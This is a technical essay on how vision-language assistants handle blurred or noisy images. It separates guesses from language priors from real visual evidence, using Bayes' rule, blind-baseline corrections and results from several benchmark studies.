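Some assistants, such as Gemma 4 12B, have no pretrained vision encoder to exchange. The language model receives image patches after little more than a simple conversion and learns to interpret them in its own layers.

The two-by-two experiment does not work for assistants whose encoder and language model are one network. Representation and utilization failures can still occur in them. For instance, early layers may discard the shape of a blurred ear, or later layers may fail to use it. Researchers can look for the layer where the evidence disappears, as they do in other assistants, but they cannot attribute the loss to the encoder or the language model.

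In principle, models without a vision encoder offer a useful test of the encoder view, because converting image patches into the language model's input vectors need not lose any information. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 768 numbers, and the vectors usually hold several thousand. If caption-trained encoders are responsible for losing faint detail, a model without one should lose less accuracy to blur than an otherwise similar model with one.

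Otherwise similar models are hard to find. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, the model without an encoder scored only two or three points higher on digits with the picture than without it. Blur could lower its score by little more than that, so a small drop would not show whether the model is robust. A fair test needs an encoder-free model that reads sharp documents about as well as the model with an encoder, and it would probably have seen much more visual data during its own training. Any difference under blur could then come from the data instead of the missing encoder.

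## Whether right answers on degraded images rest on evidence or on guesses

Researchers who swap parts of an assistant compare how many answers each version gets right. But an assistant can correctly answer "whippet" for a blurred photograph either because the visual tokens still carry evidence of a whippet or because its language model would rate "whippet" most likely without that evidence. A larger language model may therefore score better on blurred pictures just by guessing better.

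### Prior odds and visual evidence

Bayes' rule separates expectation from evidence. For a question with the answers "yes" and "no", it reads

odds of "yes" given the picture = odds of "yes" before the picture × strength of the visual evidence

Odds of 9 to 1 mean a probability of 90%. The strength of the evidence is how often the visual signal occurs when the answer is "yes", divided by how often it occurs when the answer is "no". A strength of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

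In an invented example, an assistant that follows this rule exactly gets 1,000 photographs of desks and the question "Is there a mouse next to the keyboard?" There is a mouse in 900 of them, and before looking, the assistant puts the odds of a mouse at 9 to 1. In sharp photographs, the evidence for or against a mouse has a strength of 100, and about 99% of the answers are right. Blur reduces the strength to 3, because the patch beside the keyboard now looks like a mouse in 75% of the photographs with a mouse and 25% of those without one.

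| Blurred patch | Photographs with a mouse | Photographs without | Odds of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a mouse | 675 | 25 | 9 × 3 = 27 to 1 |
| Doesn't look like a mouse | 225 | 75 | 9 × 1/3 = 3 to 1 |

The odds favour "yes" in both rows, so the assistant answers "yes" every time and is right 900 times. It is wrong about all 100 desks without a mouse, with 96% confidence on 25 of them and 75% on the rest. Its accuracy falls only from 99% to 90%, but an assistant that answered "yes" without any picture would also score 90%, so the small drop does not show that the assistant is robust.

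On 1,000 desks of which only half have a mouse, the same assistant would still always answer "yes" and score 50%. If it ignored its expectation and used only the patch, it would score 75% on either set. Relying on its expectation therefore raises its score by 15 points on ordinary desks and lowers it by 25 points when only half the desks have a mouse.

The assistant's expectation of what an image shows comes mostly from the language model, while the strength of the visual evidence depends on every part of the pipeline. An answer reflects only the product of the two, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

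### Subtracting what the model scores without the picture

A simple correction for guessing uses the blind baseline:

share of the image's contribution that survives = (degraded − blind) / (clean − blind)

The formula assumes that the evidence survives degradation in a share k of the questions, that the model answers these as accurately as it did with clean pictures, and that it answers the rest as accurately as it would with no picture. Accuracy on degraded pictures is then k × clean + (1 − k) × blind, so k = (degraded − blind) / (clean − blind). Blind accuracy has to be measured separately for each model. A model that scores 80% on clean pictures, 72% on degraded ones and 55% blind has kept 90% of its accuracy but only 17/25 = 68% of what the image contributed.

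*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores needed for this correction. It tested seven open assistants on POPE, which asks whether an object is present, and on A-OKVQA, whose questions also require general knowledge. One treatment, which the paper's results call blur, blended each picture with random noise that made up 75% of the mixture. The last two columns below apply the formula to these scores.

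| Model, test | Clean | Noisy | No image | Accuracy kept | Image's contribution kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, POPE | 94% | 72% | 50% | 77% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, POPE | 95% | 65% | 50% | 68% | 33% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, POPE | 97% | 71% | 50% | 73% | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, POPE | 96% | 60% | 50% | 63% | 22% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, A-OKVQA | 77% | 64% | 38% | 83% | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, A-OKVQA | 86% | 70% | 47% | 81% | 59% |
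| Qwen3-VL 8B, A-OKVQA | 89% | 70% | 47% | 79% | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, A-OKVQA | 90% | 73% | 51% | 81% | 56% |

Under noise, the three sizes of Qwen model kept about the same share of the image's contribution on A-OKVQA, and the largest kept the least on POPE. If a strong language model made up for noise, the larger models should have kept more. The POPE figures are rough, because they come from only 300 questions and each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The three models also differ in more than size, since Alibaba trained each one separately.

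Correcting for the blind baseline can also show that right answers rest on the image. Lan and colleagues randomly deleted 75% of the visual tokens before they reached the language model, and LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE fell by only about 3 points. Since the blind baseline is 50%, the model kept about 93% of the accuracy the image had added. The team suggests language priors and redundancy among the tokens as possible explanations for such stability. Redundancy fits better here, because the encoder had already spread information across the tokens.

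The baseline in this formula is hard to choose. Lan and colleagues used a black picture for their "no image" condition. Six of the seven assistants answered "no" to nearly every POPE question, which gives about 50% because half the right answers are "no". Wani, Suglia and colleagues found the same lean towards "no" with blank pictures in *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026). "No" is a sensible answer to whether a black picture contains a baseball glove, so this baseline may reveal little about what the language model expects in a real scene.

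Noise can also lead a model to guess differently than a black picture does. Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) scored 94% on clean POPE pictures, 57% on black ones and 54% on noisy ones, so its surviving contribution was −8%. Pure noise would be a better baseline for noisy pictures.

Because of the lean towards "no", a correct "no" on a noisy picture is weak evidence that a model detected anything. In a version of the test with a third answer option, LLaVA-1.5 answered 94% of the "no" questions correctly under heavy noise, but only 53% of the "yes" questions.

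### Offering "unknown" as an answer

The third option was "unknown". A model that can detect when a picture no longer supports an answer should choose it more often as the picture gets worse. The table gives the share of POPE questions on which each model chose "unknown".

| Model | Original | Fully black | Three quarters black | 75% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 1% | 0% | 5% | 81% |
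| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 0% | 9% | 78% |
| Molmo 7B | 1% | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| InternVL3 8B | 0% | 11% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the two largest models chose "unknown" for most of the noisy pictures. This suggests that a larger language model may be better at judging when the evidence is too weak.

The scores of the largest Qwen model support that interpretation. When it could answer "unknown", it gave a definite answer to 19% of the noisy questions and was right on 15% of all of them, so about 79% of its definite answers were right. Without that option, it was right on 60% of the questions. If its definite answers were the same in both tests, it was right without the option on about (60 − 15)/81 = 56% of the questions it marked "unknown" in the other test, little better than a coin toss. It seems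 to have withheld answers mostly where it would have been guessing.

Gemma used the option almost as often but less selectively. All its definite answers under heavy noise were "yes", and about 59% of them were right.

The experiment can't show that size is the reason. The rate of "unknown" answers in the Qwen series runs 3%, 0% and 81%, and the jump at one model could come from a difference in training. The 8-billion-parameter model never wrote "unknown", but it may still have had some internal sign of doubt. In the yes/no test on the same noisy pictures, it scored 71% against 60% for the largest model, so it had more evidence or used it better. The largest model never chose "unknown" for a fully black picture, so its choice depends on the kind of degraded picture as well as on how much evidence is missing.

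### Right answers with weaker support

An assistant's confidence can fall anywhere between a sure answer and "unknown". Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) measure how this confidence changes when images are degraded, in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*. They built a test called BENCH-C from 849 multiple-choice questions in six existing benchmarks. They made 95 degraded copies of each picture, using 19 kinds of degradation at five severities, and tested 13 assistants.

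For each question, they compare the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options before and after degradation. They use two quantities:

- C = |correct − top probability|, where "correct" is 1 if the model's top option is right and 0 if it is wrong. C is small for a confident right answer or a hesitant wrong one.
- S = the entropy of the probabilities divided by its maximum, which is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if the options share it equally.

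With ΔC and ΔS for the changes caused by degradation, the Robustness Alignment Score is

RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊ [−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊ [−ΔC]₊

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The middle term deducts extra if confidence fits correctness less well and the probabilities have also become more concentrated, as when a model grows surer of a wrong answer. The last term reduces the reward for an improvement that comes with more hesitation.

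Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.90 on the sharp picture and 0.50 on the blurred one, but still ranks it first. C rises from 0.10 to 0.50 and the probabilities are more spread out, so neither deduction applies and the score is −0.40. Accuracy stays the same because the model still picks the right option. The team calls this silent degradation.

The average results for all models and degradations show how much of it there was:

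| Answer on clean picture → on degraded copy | Share of cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 39.9% | −0.019 |
| Right → wrong | 12.0% | −0.709 |
| Wrong → right | 4.8% | +0.462 |
| Wrong → wrong | 43.2% | −0.021 |

Silent degradation was small on average, with the probability of the right option falling by about 2 points in the first row. That row contributes about −0.008 to the overall average of −0.08, while the answers that went from right to wrong contribute −0.085. Most of the harm measured by the score therefore already shows up in the accuracy, although the average could hide large losses of confidence on some pictures.

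A loss of confidence may also be appropriate. In the desk example, an assistant that reasons perfectly becomes less sure that there is a mouse as the picture blurs, and this would count against it in the score.

The score also doesn't distinguish an assistant that uses the picture well from one that ignores it. An assistant that ignored its pictures would score exactly 0, because degradation would change none of its probabilities. All 13 real models scored lower, between −0.049 and −0.118. Qwen2.5-VL scored worst, although it had the highest accuracy on both clean (66.7%) and degraded (55.2%) pictures. A model that gets more from clean pictures can lose more when they are degraded, and Sui and colleagues don't subtract a blind baseline.

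Wani and colleagues looked for hidden changes in a model's internal vectors rather than in its probabilities. They slightly shifted, cropped, rescaled or rotated pictures, or printed a sentence such as "Answer is B" on them, and compared the vectors at the language model's last layer with those for the original pictures. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, small shifts moved the vectors by about 4% of the typical distance between the vectors of two unrelated pictures, and rotation moved them by 9%. The printed sentences moved them by 78% but changed the answer only 19% of the time.

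The 78% figure is easy to misinterpret because it comes from vectors averaged over an answer the model wrote freely, and a change of wording alone can change those vectors. With the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the same measure gave only 18%. A printed false answer is also misleading evidence, like an adversarial perturbation. In the same study's tests on 100 photographs, blur, compression and noise changed 8.0%, 7.4% and 2.9% of the answers, respectively.

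Wani and colleagues state that their measurements do not show where the drift begins. They took every vector from the last layer of the language model, where changes that started in the encoder, the projector or an earlier layer have already mixed. Their study is evidence that a model's internal state can change while its answer stays the same, but it doesn't favour any of the four views about the cause.

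An answer can also stay the same because the picture hardly affected it, as probably happened with BLIP-2. On SEED-Bench, a general set of multiple-choice questions, the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model was right 33% of the time, while guessing among four options would give 25%. At least one alteration changed its answer for 20% of the pictures. The larger version was right more often, 56% of the time, but it also changed its answer more often, for 26% of the pictures.

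### Degraded pictures that raise the score

Sui and colleagues report that mild degradation can raise accuracy while making the probabilities that models assign to the answer options less reliable. Any such gains must be limited to particular conditions, because all 13 models they tested lost 4.0 to 11.5 points of accuracy on average across all degradations and severities.

Random changes in a model's answers can produce a gain like this. In BENCH-C, degradation turned 23% of right answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers right. At those rates, a model that is right on 20 of 100 clean pictures would lose 4.6 right answers and gain 8, raising its accuracy by 3.4 points. A gain is possible at these rates whenever clean accuracy is below about 30%, so weak models can evidently improve when their answers change at random. The rates are averages that will differ between models, and they are higher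 than in ordinary use because the BENCH-C team selected questions on which three small assistants changed their answers under degradation. The team also followed each question through the five severities and found that some corrected answers became wrong again at a higher severity, as unstable guesses would.

Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, propose that degradation can instead help a model focus on the relevant parts of an image. They added noise, two kinds of blur, snow or fog to the pictures in several benchmarks, including MathVista, which consists of mathematical questions about pictures, and TextVQA, which requires reading text in them.

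| Model | MathVista, clean | MathVista, degraded | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 23.3 | 24.1 to 24.8 | 58.2 | 53.2 to 57.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 26.5 | 25.2 to 30.7 | 63.8 | 51.5 to 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 61.6 | 52.9 to 61.6 | 77.9 | 54.2 to 73.7 |

Degradation lowered every reading score. The gains on MathVista occurred in the two LLaVA models, whose scores on clean images are in the range where random changes could help. The strongest model gained nothing on any benchmark. Random changes explain the gains on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, less well, because LLaVA-1.5 was right on about 65% of the questions with pictures and still gained up to 0.7 points.

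To explain the gains, the team measured which image regions LLaVA-1.5 attends to when answering. They divided each region's attention by the attention it received when the prompt asked only for a general description, to isolate the regions that matter for the question. They then computed the entropy of the resulting map, which is low when attention concentrates on a few regions. On ScienceQA, entropy generally fell as the degradation became more severe. They also applied the logit lens to one picture of a germinating plant. At the last layer, one visual token yielded the fitting word "plants" for the noisy version and irrelevant words for the original.

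Xing and colleagues cautiously suggest that degradation may suppress irrelevant detail and steer the model towards the regions that matter. By the data processing inequality, any real gain must come from evidence in the original image that some part of the assistant had failed to extract or use. The attention explanation implies that the language model failed to use evidence in the clean image, and that noise happened to reduce this failure. This would explain errors on clean images, but it leaves open why the same model's reading gets worse under the same noise.

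The measurements don't establish that explanation. Entropy measures how concentrated attention is, not whether it falls on the right region. Attention could also narrow because noise has destroyed evidence and left only a few informative patches. Another possibility is that the encoder happens to extract the relevant shapes better from a smoothed picture.

Some of the gains may be artefacts. LLaVA-1.5 scored 28.7 on MMMU, a set of college exam questions, with the original pictures. With degraded pictures that had been processed by restoration software, it scored exactly 31.0 for all five types of degradation, although the team used different software for weather than for noise and blur. The identical scores suggest that the restored pictures did not affect the answers, perhaps because of a processing fault. If so, the model did better on this test when the pictures played no part. Testing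 the model without pictures would have shown whether this was the case. The paper also gives two scores for LLaVA-1.5 on the reasoning part of another benchmark, MME, with the original pictures, 357.85 in one comparison and 316.43 in another. That difference is larger than the effect of any of the five degradations on the same score.

### When relying on context is good inference

Defenders of these assistants can reply that anyone should use expectations to interpret a bad picture. A person who sees a grey smudge next to a keyboard will call it a mouse and usually be right. In the invented example, always answering "yes" is the best policy for ordinary desks. The keyboard is also visual evidence, and a language model that uses it to interpret the smudge is combining patches, much as LLaVA-1.5 did when Takishita and colleagues cut part of an animal off from its surroundings inside the encoder.

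This reply is right about smudges, but it doesn't cover a model that sticks to its expectation when the picture clearly contradicts it. Lan and colleagues tested for this by altering POPE pictures that contain the object the model is asked about. In one version they blackened the object's pixels, which leaves its outline. In another they blackened the whole box around it, and in a third they used an image editor to replace the object with an unrelated one. The table gives the share of "yes" answers.

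| Model | Original | Object black | Box black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |

Answering "yes" about a blackened object can be a reasonable inference, because the outline may be enough to recognise a fork. Even when the whole box is black, the surroundings may make the object likely. After the replacement, the picture is sharp and shows something else, but the models still answered "yes" to 27% to 63% of the questions. The larger Qwen models did no better than the smallest, although with 117 pictures the differences among the three could be chance.

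The team also measured the models' preference as log p(yes) − log p(no), the logarithm of the odds in Bayes' rule. Converted back, the average odds of "yes" were about 96 to 1 for the original pictures, 9 to 1 with the object black and 3 to 1 with the box black. After the replacement they were still nearly 3 to 1, compared with about even odds for a black picture, so the surroundings roughly tripled the odds of "yes" even though the object was gone.

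This means the correction for guessing is incomplete. A blind baseline measures how often a model guesses correctly from the question alone. It misses guesses made after the model has recognised a kitchen or a desk, so the formula counts those correct guesses as part of the image's contribution. In the table of noisy pictures, the 50% that LLaVA-1.5 kept on POPE may therefore include guesses based on the general scene, which survives noise much better than a small object does.

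Unusual scenes can show whether an assistant is using evidence or guessing. Researchers could collect equal numbers of photographs of desks with and without a mouse, degrade both groups, and report accuracy for each. If blur left the assistant right on every desk with a mouse and wrong on every desk without one, that would suggest it was guessing from what desks usually hold. An assistant that still used evidence from the image would lose accuracy on both groups at a similar rate.

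Tests with replaced objects would be stricter if researchers also blurred the edited pictures at each severity. A model that infers well should rarely answer "yes" while the new object is recognisable, then do so more often but less confidently as the blur removes it. If it often answers "yes" even at the mildest severity, it is relying too much on context.

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, is a further check, but only if the test includes unusual scenes. The invented assistant is perfectly calibrated on ordinary desks, but so is an assistant that ignores the pictures and always answers "yes" with 90% confidence. On the set where half the desks have a mouse, the invented assistant's "yes" answers would be right 75% of the time when its confidence is 96%, and only 25% of the time when its confidence is 75%.
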